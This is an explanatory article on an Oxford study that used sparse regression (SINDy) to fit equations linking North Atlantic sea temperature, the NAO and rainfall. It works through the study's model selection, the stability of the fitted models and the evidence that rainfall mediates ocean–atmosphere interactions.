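A slow cycle is hard to detect in such data, as a rough calculation that is not in the paper shows. Suppose the NAO index varies at random from month to month with a standard deviation of 1, and a 20-year cycle also moves it up and down by 0.3. At its fastest, the cycle changes the index by 0.3 × 2π / 240, or about 0.008 a month. The random part of the tendency has a standard deviation of √2 / 12, or about 0.12, which is 15 times as large. Another common method, which calculates each tendency from the months on both sides, would reduce the random part by about 30%.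 The AMV is much easier to work with, because sea temperature changes little from one month to the next.

Smoothing also changes what a value of 1 means. In the monthly rainfall index, a value above 1 occurs in about one month in six if the values follow a bell curve. But if the team smoothed the indices after scaling them, as the paper describes, and the months were unrelated, a smoothed value of 1 would be about 3.5 standard deviations above normal. Values that follow a bell curve exceed that level less than once in 3,000 independent cases.

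Real rainfall anomalies probably persist somewhat from month to month, so the true contrast is probably smaller. Still, P = 1 in the smoothed data would mean a whole year averaging as wet as a distinctly wet month. The equations may have been fitted to few such values, so their behaviour there may be partly extrapolation.

### How much 73 years can show

The training data cover 876 months, which include only about seven alternating high and low phases of a 20-year cycle, and more frequent measurements would not add more phases.

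Averaging over whole decades gives a similar count, since 73 years provide only seven separate ten-year averages for each of the three indices. That makes 21 numbers, fewer than the 26 coefficients in the team's chosen model. With only seven pairs of independent values, two unrelated quantities have a 5% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.75, positive or negative. These rough estimates are not from the paper, but they show how easily a pattern over decades could arise by chance.

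SINDy has more information to use than decade averages because it also uses the changes from one year to the next. If the same rules govern fast and slow changes, the many fast changes help to estimate the coefficients, and running the equations forward then produces the slow behaviour. This is a strong assumption for the North Atlantic, where a positive NAO seems to cool the subpolar ocean at first and warm it years later.

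The short record also limits how many variables the team can include. Nicoll and colleagues write that separate variables for heat and fresh water would make it easier to tell the two effects of rain apart, but would also increase the risk of overfitting with so little data.

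## How was one set of equations chosen from 344 candidates?

Nicoll and colleagues measured how accurately each of their 344 models predicted monthly changes in the three indices, and checked how the models behaved over 50,000 simulated years. A ten-term model balanced accuracy and length well, but in long runs its values stopped changing. The team instead chose a model with 26 of the 30 possible terms.

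### Error against number of terms

To measure a model's error, you put the observed values of A, N and P for one month of the validation years (1940–1949) into its equations, which predict a tendency for each index. If they predict that the pressure index will rise by 0.05 in a month and it actually rises by 0.08, the error is 0.03. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors.

An extra term can never worsen the best fit to the training data, because the regression can set its coefficient to zero. But it can increase the error in the validation years through overfitting.

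Suppose four models have these results (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Terms | Error |
|---|---|---|
| W | 8 | 0.50 |
| X | 10 | 0.30 |
| Y | 12 | 0.35 |
| Z | 16 | 0.28 |

Y is a poor choice, because X has fewer terms and a smaller error. W, X and Z form the Pareto front, the models whose error you cannot lower without adding terms. A common rule is to pick the model at the bend, or knee, of the front, where the error stops falling steeply. Here that model is X, because the six extra terms in Z lower the error by only 0.02.

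The knee in the Oxford results is at about ten terms, and Nicoll and colleagues write that they could have chosen the ten-term model for that reason. The validation years contain only ten non-overlapping 12-month averages of each index, so small differences in error beyond the knee may be due to chance. The front changed little when the team used other parts of 1900–1949 as validation data, so the knee is probably not peculiar to the 1940s.

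Statisticians have more formal rules for such choices. *Model selection for dynamical systems via sparse regression and information criteria* (2017) applies two of them, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), to SINDy models near the Pareto front. Both penalise extra terms. For a regression, AIC is usually

n ln(error) + 2k

where n is the number of data values, k is the number of terms, and the lowest score wins. Going from ten terms to 26 adds 32 to the score. If all 2,628 monthly values in the training record were independent, the larger model would win by reducing the error by just over 1%. If you count only the 219 non-overlapping 12-month averages, it would need a reduction of about 14%. The Oxford paper uses neither criterion. These rough figures show how much the choice depends on the amount of independent information in the record.

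### Why the team ran the models for so long

A good fit to monthly changes does not guarantee realistic behaviour over decades, and *Constructing differential equations using only a scalar time-series* (2022) gives an example from a chaotic system. Regression on powers up to the eighth reproduced short stretches of the data fairly easily, but did not easily reproduce how often each value occurs in the long run.

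Squared terms can also make a model's values become infinite in a finite time. For example, if dx/dt = x² and x starts at 1, x doubles to 2 after 0.5 units of time, to 4 after another 0.25, and to 8 after another 0.125. The intervals keep halving and add up to 1, so x becomes infinite at time 1. *Fundamental limitations of ad hoc linear and quadratic multi-level regression models* (2012) proves that similar blow-ups occur in a family of quadratic models fitted to data. The 2005 model that the anonymous referee compared with the Oxford equations belongs to this family.

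One remedy is to restrict the equations during the fit. *Physics constrained nonlinear regression models for time series* introduces quadratic models with physical constraints, and *Promoting global stability in data-driven models of quadratic nonlinear dynamics* (2021) presents "trapping SINDy", which favours equations whose solutions stay within bounds. Nicoll and colleagues instead fitted their models without such a constraint and examined the long-term behaviour afterwards. It varied with the number of terms:

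| Terms | Long-run behaviour | Power spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | Comes to rest, repeats a loop, or blows up | Unrealistic |
| 14–20 | Comes to rest or repeats a loop | Unrealistic, with sharp spikes where the model loops |
| 21–30 | Varies irregularly without blowing up | Broad, like the observations |

### The ten-term model comes to rest

The ten-term model is

τ dA/dt = −1.61N − 1.63NP

τ dN/dt = 1.21A − 0.66A² + 2.39AP + 1.58NP

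τ dP/dt = 0.95A² − 0.62N² − 1.37AP − 1.41NP

The factor τ (tau) is 120 months, so the right-hand sides give changes per decade. For example, if N is 0.5 and P is zero, A falls at a rate of about 0.8 per decade.

When the team ran these equations, every solution ended at a fixed point, a state in which all three tendencies are zero. The weight on the spring has one fixed point, where it hangs still. Nicoll and colleagues list five fixed points for the ten-term model, and you can find them by hand.

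The right-hand side of the sea temperature equation equals −N(1.61 + 1.63P). It is zero only if N = 0 or P = −1.61/1.63 = −0.99. Suppose that N = 0 and A is not zero. Then you can divide the other two equations by A, which leaves

1.21 − 0.66A + 2.39P = 0

0.95A − 1.37P = 0

The rainfall equation gives P = 0.69A. Substituting this into the pressure equation gives A ≈ −1.2 and P ≈ −0.84, which represents a cool ocean with little rain. If P = −0.99 instead, similar algebra gives three more points with nonzero A, close to the paper's values of −3.29, −1.04 and 0.83.

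The remaining resting state in the paper is A = 0, N = 0, P = −0.99. But every term in the model contains A or N, so when both are zero, nothing changes at any value of P. The model therefore has a line of resting states, and the paper lists only one point on it.

That observation comes from checking the printed equations and does not appear in the paper. A further check shows that, with the printed coefficients, the four points away from the line are all unstable. The paper states that all five points are stable, meaning that the model returns to them after a small push. At the point with A ≈ −1.2, the growth rates of small disturbances add up to 1.58P − 1.37A − 1.41N, or about +0.3 per decade. Because this total is positive, at least one kind of disturbance grows. Rounding the coefficients to two decimals cannot explain a difference this large.

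The model can still come to rest on the line. When A and N are small, the equations for them are approximately

τ dA/dt = −(1.61 + 1.63P)N

τ dN/dt = (1.21 + 2.39P)A + 1.58PN

When P is near zero, this resembles the weight on the spring, with A and N in place of distance and velocity. The last term acts as friction when P is negative and makes the swings grow when P is positive, so A and N spiral to zero if P is between −0.51 and 0. They also shrink to zero if P is below −0.99, so the paper's point on the line is at the edge of a stable range. Nicoll and colleagues may have listed algebraic solutions rather than the states where their simulations ended.

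None of this rescues the ten-term model. Wherever it stops, it cannot keep producing variations by itself, which is why the team rejected it.

### The 16-term model repeats itself

With six more terms, the model becomes

τ dA/dt = −1.69N + 0.52A² + 0.59P² − 1.53AP − 1.93NP

τ dN/dt = −0.90 + 1.33A − 0.65A² + 0.71P² − 0.81AN + 1.94AP + 1.64NP

τ dP/dt = 0.82A² − 0.74N² − 1.35AP − 1.43NP

The new terms remove the line of resting states. If A and N are zero, the sea temperature can stay steady only if P is zero too, and then the constant term, −0.90, makes the pressure index fall.

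This model is also on the Pareto front. In the team's simulation it settled into a limit cycle, a closed loop that it repeats forever. A pendulum clock behaves similarly, because its mechanism gradually brings the pendulum back to its usual swing after a small push. A weight on a frictionless spring also repeats its motion, but this isn't a limit cycle because a push permanently changes the size of the bounce.

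The team rejected the 16-term model because it produces a loop that repeats exactly, while the observed North Atlantic is less regular. The power spectrum of an exact loop has sharp spikes at the loop's period and at one-half, one-third and smaller fractions of it, but the observed variation is spread across a broad range of periods.

### Models with 21 or more terms are chaotic

Nicoll and colleagues report that all the models with at least 21 terms have chaotic attractors. Like the Lorenz system, these models stay within a limited region but never repeat exactly. In the 26-term model, the path traced by the values of A, N and P has two wings, as in Lorenz's equations.

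The paper bases its description on the shape of this path and the broad spectra. It does not report how fast two nearly identical simulations separate, which is the usual measure of chaos. It mentions "elements of" transient chaos, which is irregular motion that eventually stops. The plotted simulation of the 26-term model runs for 50,000 years from one random starting point, so the irregularity is at least very long-lived, but a single run cannot rule out that the model stops or blows up from another starting point.

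The 26-term model has the smallest validation error of all 344 candidates, which makes it the last point on the Pareto front. It also has a broad spectrum, but it produces little of the observed variation at periods shorter than eight years.

### Is the chosen model sparse or simple?

The chosen model is the last point on the Pareto front, so it puts accuracy ahead of simplicity. MacLeod wrote that the team selected equations that "balanced accuracy with simplicity", which describes the ten-term model better. If the team had wanted the simplest model that passed the long-run test, they could have looked for one with about 21 terms. They report that the models with more than 20 terms have similar spectra and similar time lags between the indices, but do not explain why they chose one with about five extra terms.

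The chosen model is not sparse in the usual sense, because SINDy removed only four of the 30 terms. It dropped P from the sea temperature equation, N² from the pressure equation, and A and P from the rainfall equation. Models with 21 or more terms, including the full 30-term model, have much the same long-term behaviour, so a regression that removed nothing would have produced a similar result. SINDy was more useful for showing which terms remain as the models get smaller.

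The equations are simple compared with a full climate model, since they have three variables and fit on three lines. But each tendency is the sum of eight or nine terms, and a change in one index affects several terms at once, so it is hard to tell from the equations what the model will do.

The failure of the smaller models doesn't prove that the North Atlantic needs this much complexity. There are more than a billion ways to include or omit 30 terms, and SINDy tried very few of them. In a passage cut during revision, Nicoll and colleagues noted that as the threshold for discarding terms falls, a term that has entered tends to remain. The models therefore form nearly a single sequence, each adding terms to the last. Lorenz's equations are chaotic with only seven terms. Chaos might begin at 21 terms here because of one or two particular terms, and a smaller model that included them might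 be chaotic too.

A direct test would be to delete terms from the 26-term model one at a time and rerun it. The anonymous referee suggested such experiments in the discussion of the preprint by Nicoll and colleagues, and the published paper mentions them as possible later work.

The long-run test also favours complexity because it requires the equations to produce all their irregularity without random forcing. A weight on a spring with friction soon stops in still air but keeps moving in a gusty wind. The real ocean is constantly exposed to random weather, so a model that comes to rest or repeats a loop might behave realistically once noise is added. The 16-term model looks like a good candidate because the spikes in its spectrum are close to the broad peaks of the 26-term model. Nicoll and colleagues suggest that the real 20-year cycle is a damped oscillation that the atmosphere keeps going,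 and such an oscillation would die out without forcing. They do not report testing the smaller models with noise.

### The risk of overfitting

The training record has only about eight non-overlapping 12-month averages of each index for each coefficient in an equation with nine terms. That is little data for a regression on year-to-year changes, but a usable fit is still possible. The team tried to limit overfitting by excluding cubic terms, taking median coefficients from resampled data and checking the errors on other years.

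The coefficients also change little from one model to the next. All ten terms of the smallest printed model appear in the larger two with the same signs, and their coefficients stay within 27% of their values in the ten-term model. The coefficients would probably change more if these terms were nearly interchangeable with the ones added later. The small changes are reassuring about the ten shared terms, although all three models come from the same data.

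The ten terms that the chosen model adds to the 16-term model make it chaotic, but they have less support than the other 16. Their coefficients range from 0.11 to 0.68, compared with 0.63 to 2.08 for the others. SINDy discards terms with small coefficients first, and the error had levelled off before these ten entered. The main evidence for them is therefore that the model passed the long-run test with all ten included as a group.

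Vannitsem, the other referee, suggested that the team could also choose among the models by calculating how much of the observed variation each one explains. The team calculated this for the 26-term model and agreed that it could help with selection, but did not publish a comparison with the other candidates.

The test years, 1900 to 1939, were not completely separate from the choice of model. MacLeod wrote that the records from those years "played no part in building" the equations, which is true of the coefficients. But the team compared the simulations with observed spectra covering 1900–2022, and the alternative validation periods also came from 1900–1949. The effect on the forecast tests is probably small, because the team used the spectra mainly to reject models that came to rest or repeated a loop, and models with more than 20 terms all had similar spectra.

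## What do the three equations say?

The 26-term model gives the rates of change of sea temperature (A), the pressure difference (N) and rainfall (P):

τ dA/dt = −0.29 − 0.18A − 1.75N + 0.67A² − 0.11N² + 0.67P² + 0.51AN − 1.72AP − 2.07NP

τ dN/dt = −1.05 + 1.45A + 0.57N − 0.53P − 0.63A² + 0.66P² − 0.91AN + 2.08AP + 1.74NP

τ dP/dt = 0.51 − 0.68N + 0.85A² − 0.72N² + 0.12P² + 0.34AN − 1.44AP − 1.38NP

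As in the smaller models, τ is 120 months, so the right-hand sides give changes per decade. Nicoll and colleagues chose ten years because they expected the fit to capture slow changes.

The worked examples that follow are not in the paper. They use its published coefficients, which the team rounded to two decimals.

### One month, worked through

The table shows how much each term contributes to each tendency when the ocean is warm (A = 1), the NAO is somewhat negative (N = −0.4) and rainfall is somewhat above normal (P = 0.4). A dash marks a term that SINDy removed.

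| Term | Value | Sea temperature | Pressure | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | −0.29 | −1.05 | +0.51 |
| A | 1 | −0.18 | +1.45 | – |
| N | −0.4 | +0.70 | −0.23 | +0.27 |
| P | 0.4 | – | −0.21 | – |
| A² | 1 | +0.67 | −0.63 | +0.85 |
| N² | 0.16 | −0.02 | – | −0.12 |
| P² | 0.16 | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| AN | −0.4 | −0.20 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| AP | 0.4 | −0.69 | +0.83 | −0.58 |
| NP | −0.16 | +0.33 | −0.28 | +0.22 |
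| Total per decade (before rounding) | | +0.43 | +0.35 | +1.04 |

Dividing the totals by 120 gives the changes over one month. At the end of that month, A is about 1.004, N is −0.397 and P is 0.409. The team used a more accurate version of this step, which calculates the tendencies four times within each month and takes their weighted average.

The totals are small differences between large numbers. In the pressure equation, the positive contributions add up to 2.75 and the negative ones to 2.40. The coefficient of AP differs by about 20% among the three published models, and reducing it by that much would cut the total by almost half. So you can't predict what an index will do from one or two large terms.

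### The equations in words

In the sea temperature equation, the term −1.75N means that a positive NAO cools the ocean. Nicoll and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 study by O'Reilly, Zanna and Woollings, in which slow rises in the NAO were associated with a warmer Atlantic. Both results can be right, because the equation gives the immediate rate of change, and the ocean may respond differently years later.

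The ocean has very little tendency to return to normal by itself. In the simple equation from He and colleagues' review, a warm sea cools because it loses heat to the air. The matching term here, −0.18A, would take 56 years on its own to reduce an anomaly to 37% of its size. Rainfall has more influence, through the term −1.72AP. With P at 0.5, the two terms together would make the same reduction in about ten years. With P at −0.5, they would make the anomaly grow.

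In the pressure equation, a warm ocean raises the NAO index and an equally cool one lowers it by more. The linear term, 1.45A, has the same sign as A, but the squared term, −0.63A², is negative whether the ocean is warm or cool. When N and P are zero, the two terms add up to +0.82 for A = 1 and −2.08 for A = −1, so the cool ocean's effect is about two and a half times as large. The term 0.57N makes any NAO anomaly grow, so other terms have to limit that growth.

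**Rainfall.** If N and P are zero, rainfall increases at 1.36 per decade whether A is 1 (a warm ocean) or −1 (a cool one), although you would expect a cool ocean to bring less rain. This is because the equation has no linear term in A, and 0.85A² is the same for both values.

Warm and cool oceans affect rainfall differently only once rainfall departs from normal. If you hold A at 1 and N at 0, the term −1.44AP pulls rainfall back as it increases, and P settles near 1. With A at −1, the same term pushes rainfall further from normal. P rises if it starts above about −1 and falls if it starts below. In the full model A and N change too, so neither situation lasts, but the equation has no simple rule that cool water reduces rain.

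The equations include constants partly to balance the squared terms, even though the constants make all three indices change when the whole system is at its long-term average. A averages zero over the training years, but A² is never negative and averages about 1.

### Cross terms

AN, AP and NP are cross terms, products that let one variable change the effect of another. The pressure equation contains 1.45A + 2.08AP, which equals (1.45 + 2.08P)A. The effect of each unit of sea temperature (A) therefore depends on rainfall (P). It is 1.45 when rainfall is normal (P = 0), 2.49 when P is 0.5 and 0.41 when P is −0.5.

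You can also group the same term as (2.08A)P and conclude that sea temperature alters the effect of rain. The two groupings are algebraically equivalent, but Nicoll and colleagues prefer the first, in which rain alters the effect of sea temperature. In a sentence they added during revision, they suggest that rainfall may change both the strength and the sign of the interactions between the AMV and the NAO.

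Cross terms have the largest coefficients in all three equations, but they matter less when both variables are small. In the worked example, NP has the largest coefficient in the sea temperature equation but makes only the fourth-largest contribution.

### Does a cool ocean favour a positive NAO in dry years?

The term 2.08AP led Nicoll and colleagues to a new hypothesis about rainfall and the NAO's response to sea temperature. If the ocean is cool and rainfall is below normal, A and P are both negative, so their product is positive and raises the NAO index. A cool northern Atlantic would then reinforce the positive NAO that had cooled it.

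That reasoning leaves out the other two terms through which sea temperature acts on the NAO. With N = 0, the terms that contain A are

1.45A − 0.63A² + 2.08AP

For a cool ocean with A = −1, the three terms add up to −2.08 − 2.08P, which is positive only if P is below −1. At P = −0.5, the cross term contributes +1.04, as the hypothesis requires, but the other two together contribute −2.08. The total is −1.04, so the cool ocean still lowers the NAO index, at half the rate it would with normal rainfall.

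For a warm ocean with A = 1, the sum is 0.82 + 2.08P, which changes sign at P = −0.39. For very small anomalies, the sign changes at P = −0.70. The response does not reverse at normal rainfall in any of these cases. The equations support a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the effect of a cool ocean on the NAO weakens as rainfall decreases and reverses only in very dry conditions.

How often it gets that dry depends on whether the team rescaled the indices after smoothing them, and the coefficients provide some evidence about this. An index that stays within a few units of zero for 73 years must have an average rate of change close to zero, and a regression with a constant term should roughly reproduce that. In the rainfall equation, the constant and A² together contribute about +1.36 on average, so the other terms have to cancel most of that. If smoothing had shrunk the standard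 deviations of N and P to about 0.3, the other terms could cancel little more than a third of it, whereas if all three indices had a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of about 0.5 between A and P would be enough to cancel most of it.

So the team probably did rescale the indices, although a strong LASSO penalty could also upset the balance. If it did rescale them, P would fall below −1 about one-sixth of the time, and somewhat more often when the ocean is cool, so the reversal would be uncommon but not negligible.

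### How rainfall changes the NAO's effect on the ocean

When A and N are close to zero, a small increase in N changes the sea temperature tendency by −1.75 − 2.07P per unit. This is −1.75 when rainfall is normal (P = 0), −2.79 when P is 0.5, and −0.72 when P is −0.5, so the NAO cools the ocean almost four times as strongly in the wetter case as in the drier one. When P is below about −0.85, a positive NAO warms the ocean.

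Nicoll and colleagues focus on periods when N and P are both positive, and conclude that the combination cools the ocean. The full equation gives the same result, because the linear and cross terms are then both negative. When the NAO is positive and rainfall is below normal, the cross term has a warming effect, but between P = −0.85 and P = 0 the linear term outweighs it, so the net effect is still cooling.

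The team also concludes from the term 1.74NP in the pressure equation that a wet spell reinforces a negative NAO and a dry spell weakens it. The terms that contain N add up to (0.57 − 0.91A + 1.74P)N, so an NAO anomaly of either sign grows when the bracket is positive and shrinks when it is negative. With A = 0, the bracket changes sign at P = −0.33, so a slightly dry spell still reinforces a negative NAO. With A = 1, even normal rainfall weakens a negative NAO, and the anomaly grows only when P exceeds 0.20.

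### The same terms in the smaller models

The main coefficients are similar in all three published models:

| Equation | Term | 10-term model | 16-term model | 26-term model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea temperature | N | −1.61 | −1.69 | −1.75 |
| Sea temperature | NP | −1.63 | −1.93 | −2.07 |
| Pressure | A | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| Pressure | AP | 2.39 | 1.94 | 2.08 |
| Pressure | NP | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.74 |
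| Rainfall | AP | −1.37 | −1.35 | −1.44 |
| Rainfall | NP | −1.41 | −1.43 | −1.38 |

In the rainfall equation, the AP and NP terms have almost the same coefficient in every model, so their sum is close to −1.4(A + N)P. Rainfall anomalies shrink when A + N is positive and grow when it is negative.

In the preprint, Nicoll and colleagues stated that every coefficient kept the same sign in all the fitted models. They later deleted that sentence, and the published paper makes the claim only for the main terms of these three models, where it is correct.

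The levels of rainfall at which the effects reverse are also similar:

| Model | A cool ocean (A = −1) raises N if P is below | A positive NAO warms the ocean if P is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 terms | −0.78 | −0.99 |
| 16 terms | −1.02 | −0.88 |
| 26 terms | −1.00 | −0.85 |

The second column is for N = 0, and the third is for A and N both close to zero. None of the models reverses at normal rainfall, so this result does not depend on the ten weakly supported terms that the chosen model adds to the 16-term model.

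### Similar squared terms in another study

A year before the Oxford paper appeared, Vannitsem, Liang and Pires (2025), in *Nonlinear causal dependencies as a signature of the complexity of the climate*, looked for squares and products that link eight climate indices, including the AMV and the NAO. From monthly values for 1950 to 2021, they calculated the "rate of information transfer", which measures how much one quantity raises or lowers the uncertainty about another. For each index, they tested the seven others and all 36 squares and products.

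In the unfiltered records, they found no influence from any square or product. They then removed variations faster than about a year, and many appeared. Three of them involve only the AMV and the NAO, and each has a counterpart in the Oxford equations:

| Influence found by Vannitsem and colleagues | Coefficient in the 10-, 16- and 26-term models |
|---|---|
| Square of the AMV on the NAO | −0.66, −0.65, −0.63 |
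| Square of the AMV on the AMV itself | absent, 0.52, 0.67 |
| Square of the NAO on the AMV | absent, absent, −0.11 |

Nicoll and colleagues cite these as points of agreement. The first is the most convincing, because the term appears in all three models with almost the same coefficient. The last is weak, because −0.11 is the smallest coefficient in the 26-term model. The Oxford paper describes it as a "strong influence" of the squared NAO, but Vannitsem and colleagues wrote that a strong NAO is likely to influence the AMV, using "strong" to describe the state of the NAO rather than the size of the effect.

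Nicoll and colleagues note that the earlier study also found a negative dependence on the first term, the square of the AMV, but the two results agree less than the shared sign suggests. In the Oxford equations, the negative coefficient means that this term lowers the NAO index, while in the earlier study the negative value means that it makes the NAO less variable.

The two methods are also more alike than their names suggest. With some algebra, you can rewrite the formula for the information transfer from X to Y as

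(coefficient of X in a regression for dY/dt) × (covariance of X and Y) / (variance of Y)

The covariance in the formula measures whether X and Y tend to rise and fall together. A negative coefficient gives a negative transfer only if X and Y are positively correlated, which makes the signs hard to compare. The earlier study also begins by regressing tendencies on a list of linear and quadratic terms, much as SINDy does, and it covers almost the same years, so a chance pattern in those years could show up in both studies.

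The result also depends on the filter. Vannitsem and colleagues split each record into components and chose the slow ones by eye. When they kept every second component instead, they found only two or five influences from squares and products, depending on which half they kept. They attribute this to the fast variations that this arbitrary selection included.

The studies differ on 1.45A, one of the largest Oxford terms. In the 26-term model, sea temperature affects the NAO mainly through this term and 2.08AP. Vannitsem and colleagues found that the AMV had no linear effect on the slow variations of the NAO and acted only through its square and its products with two other indices, one for air pressure over the North Pacific and North America and one for winds high above the equator. They warn that their strict significance test and short records may have missed some real influences, which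 could include a linear effect. Their study did not include rainfall, so it neither supports nor contradicts the AP and NP terms.

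## Does rainfall link the ocean and the atmosphere?

Nicoll and colleagues base their case for rainfall on the terms AP and NP, which appear in even the shortest of the 344 SINDy models, and they reason that terms which recur so often are more likely to reflect real physics. They call rainfall "an important mediator between the ocean and atmosphere" and propose that it could act in two ways, by releasing heat into the air and by adding fresh water to the sea.

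### What the recurrence can show

All 344 models share the same training years. If rainfall varied with sea temperature and pressure in an unusual way by chance between 1950 and 2022, AP and NP would recur across the models for that reason alone.

The recurrence of AP and NP in short models also adds little to what their coefficients already show. Those coefficients are among the largest, so you would expect SINDy to keep both terms.

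Rainfall (P) has its own equation only in models with five or more terms. Nicoll and colleagues suggest that changes in rainfall may be too noisy or too weak for SINDy to detect until the model includes enough of the other interactions. If you ran one of the shorter models forward, P would keep its starting value, and NP would be N multiplied by a constant. So the shortest models are evidence that present rainfall helps predict the next change in sea temperature or pressure, but they contain no feedback through rain.

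Nicoll and colleagues have dropped the preprint's claim that every coefficient kept its sign across the models, so the case for the rainfall terms now depends more on how often they occur. They cut the claim while tightening the passage and may not have found it to be false.

Rainfall could improve the equations' fit without causing changes in the sea or the winds. Observed rain over the North Atlantic increases about a year after the sea warms, and it tends to be low when the NAO is positive. Seager, Liu and colleagues studied how the NAO's winds and storms produce these changes in winter rain across the ocean, Europe and the Mediterranean. If P is mostly a response to the sea and the winds, it may improve the fit because it contains information about them that A and N miss.

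Two fairly easy tests would help answer this question. The team could leave rainfall out and fit equations for A and N alone, which would need 12 candidate terms instead of 30, and see how much worse the equations perform. They could also replace the real rainfall index with artificial ones that vary over the same periods but at the wrong times, then count how often AP and NP still appear in the equations. Nicoll and colleagues made 10,000 such artificial series to check the maps in their paper, but they do not report using them to check the equations.

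### Heat from rain near the Azores

When water vapour condenses into rain, it releases latent heat, the energy the water absorbed as it evaporated from the sea. By a rough calculation, one extra millimetre of rain a day releases about 29 watts per square metre, enough to warm the whole column of air above by about a quarter of a degree a day if no heat escaped. The warmed air expands and rises, and some of it flows away at height, which lowers the pressure at the surface.

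Nicoll and colleagues explain the term 1.74NP in the pressure equation as a feedback between rainfall and pressure. During a negative NAO, pressure near the Azores is lower than usual and more storms pass that way. The heat released as their rain forms lowers the pressure further, which makes the negative NAO last longer.

The same term raises the index when N and P are both positive, so in the equations rain also strengthens a positive NAO. This conflicts with the team's account, in which extra rain weakens a positive NAO. If rain lowered the pressure near the Azores regardless of the NAO's phase, you would expect a negative term in P alone. The 26-term model has one (−0.53P), but the 10-term and 16-term models do not.

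The location of the rain may resolve the conflict. During a positive NAO, storms pass further north, so their rain would heat the air near Iceland and lower the pressure there, raising the NAO index further. Rain would then reinforce whichever phase the NAO was in, as NP implies. The rainfall index cannot confirm this because it is a single average for the whole region.

Another study found signs of heating in both places. In *Causal oceanic feedbacks onto the winter NAO* (2024), Kolstad and O'Reilly used ERA5 data for 1940–2022 to measure how closely each November's sea temperatures north of 20°N matched the pattern that tends to come before a positive NAO. This pattern has slightly cool water in the subpolar Atlantic and much warmer water further south. When the match was one standard deviation above average, the February NAO index was 0.39 standard deviations above average. The November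 NAO did not help predict the NAO in January or February, so persistent winds cannot explain the link. The 0.39 is probably a little too high, because Kolstad and O'Reilly derived the temperature pattern from the same winters.

They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another could pass through a third. Suppose a rise of one unit in the November index reduces February rain off Portugal by 0.4, and each unit of rain there lowers the NAO index by 0.5 (both numbers are invented). The effect that could pass through rain is then −0.4 × −0.5 = 0.2, about half of the total effect of 0.39.

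Convective rain, which comes from rising columns of moist air, passed the test off the Iberian Peninsula, most clearly in February. It was heavier there when the NAO was negative. It also passed south of Greenland in February and north of Iceland in January, and was heavier in both places when the NAO was positive. This supports the idea that rain reinforces both phases of the NAO.

Kolstad and O'Reilly's study is the most direct support for the heating mechanism, but it overlaps heavily with the Oxford study. Of the 83 years Kolstad and O'Reilly used, 73 are also the Oxford training years, and both teams relied on ERA5's largely modelled rainfall. The opposite order, in which the sea affects the NAO and the NAO then affects the rain, also passed Kolstad and O'Reilly's test. They interpret this as a feedback loop and note that statistics alone cannot show which order is more valid.

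In a follow-up, *Deficient ocean–atmosphere feedbacks constrain seasonal NAO prediction*, Kolstad (2026) tried to separate the two directions of influence. He studied heat flow from the sea to the air and the temperature contrasts that help storms grow, but did not study rain. After he removed the variation that accompanied the winter's NAO, a modest part of the influence of November sea temperatures on the temperature contrasts remained. Over parts of the subpolar Atlantic, the apparent role of the heat flow came largely from the NAO's effect on it. Since rain depends on both heat flow and storms, it may also be more a result of the NAO than a cause.

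Kolstad and O'Reilly also tested a different link from the one in the Oxford equations. They tested mediation, in which the sea changes the rain and the rain changes the NAO. In the Oxford equations, the term AP means that the amount of rain, whatever its cause, changes how strongly the sea affects the NAO. Testing that would require comparing the effect of the same sea temperatures in wet and dry winters, which they did not do.

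### From one winter to a decade

A mechanism that works within one winter could still matter over decades. *Predictable Decadal Forcing of the North Atlantic Jet Stream* identifies the subpolar Atlantic as the only source of a sea temperature signal common to reanalysis data and two forecast models. The predictability of the jet stream's speed accounts for that of the NAO over decades, and is consistent with a small, steady influence from this region that acts within a single season. Because the ocean changes slowly, it would push the winds in a similar direction each winter. Over ten winters, much of the random weather would average out and the ocean's effect would be easier to see.

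Forecasting systems provide further evidence that the ocean matters. In *Ocean–Atmosphere Feedbacks Key to NAO Decadal Predictability* (2025), Patrizio and colleagues compared several decadal prediction systems with observations. The systems' skill in predicting the NAO varied considerably and was related to the strength of a positive feedback between the NAO and sea temperatures in the subpolar Atlantic. Even in the most skilful systems, this feedback may be weaker than in the real world. A delayed feedback through the ocean circulation counteracts this positive feedback.

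These results support one part of the Oxford hypothesis, that the ocean affects the NAO, but they do not show that rain alters this effect. They are not fully independent of the Oxford study, because Doug Smith co-wrote a conference abstract on the same work with Athanasiadis, Patrizio and colleagues (2025).

### Fresh water in the Labrador Sea

The Labrador Sea, between Canada and Greenland, is one of the places where surface water becomes dense enough in winter to sink. Rain makes the surface water less salty and therefore less dense, so it has to cool more before it can sink. If less water sinks, the AMOC weakens and carries less heat north, and the North Atlantic cools.

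Nicoll and colleagues use this mechanism to help explain the term −2.07NP in the sea temperature equation, which has a cooling effect when N and P are both positive. They add that the winds of a positive NAO weaken the subpolar part of the overturning for several months, which would reinforce the effect of the rain.

By a rough calculation, an extra millimetre of rain a day for three months adds 90 millimetres of fresh water, enough to lower the salinity of the top 100 metres of the ocean by about 0.03 grams per kilogram. In cold water, that reduces the density about as much as a quarter of a degree of warming. If winter storms mix the water down to 1,000 metres, the effect is only a tenth as large. Rain can therefore affect the water's density, but an ordinary change in temperature could easily outweigh it.

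Earlier research supports individual steps. Nicoll and colleagues cite work by Josey and Marsh (2005) and Myers and colleagues (2007) on how rain affects the salinity of the upper ocean, and several other studies on how fresh water in sinking regions affects the AMOC. Salinity anomalies can also last a long time. A warm patch of sea loses its extra heat to the air, but *Investigation of the Drivers of Sea Surface Salinity and North Atlantic Climate* (Liu, Kwon and Frankignoul, 2025) explains that no comparable surface process directly removes a salinity anomaly.

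The rest of the study by Liu and colleagues suggests that rain is less important. They compared a simple model of sea temperature and salinity with 3,612 years of output from a full climate model. When the NAO is positive, stronger westerlies increase both evaporation and rain over the subpolar Atlantic, which have opposite effects on salinity. They also cite a 2003 study by Mignot and Frankignoul, which found that wind-driven surface currents may affect salinity more than local rain and evaporation, especially where the NAO's influence is strong. Nicoll and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that fresh water affects the AMOC. Both findings can be true, but in that case currents, rather than rain, may carry much of the fresh water.

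The mechanism depends on extra rain over the Labrador Sea during a positive NAO, but the Oxford maps show less rain there on the 20-year timescale. The rainfall index for the whole region also tends to be low when the NAO is positive, so the combination the team describes, with N and P both high, is the less common one.

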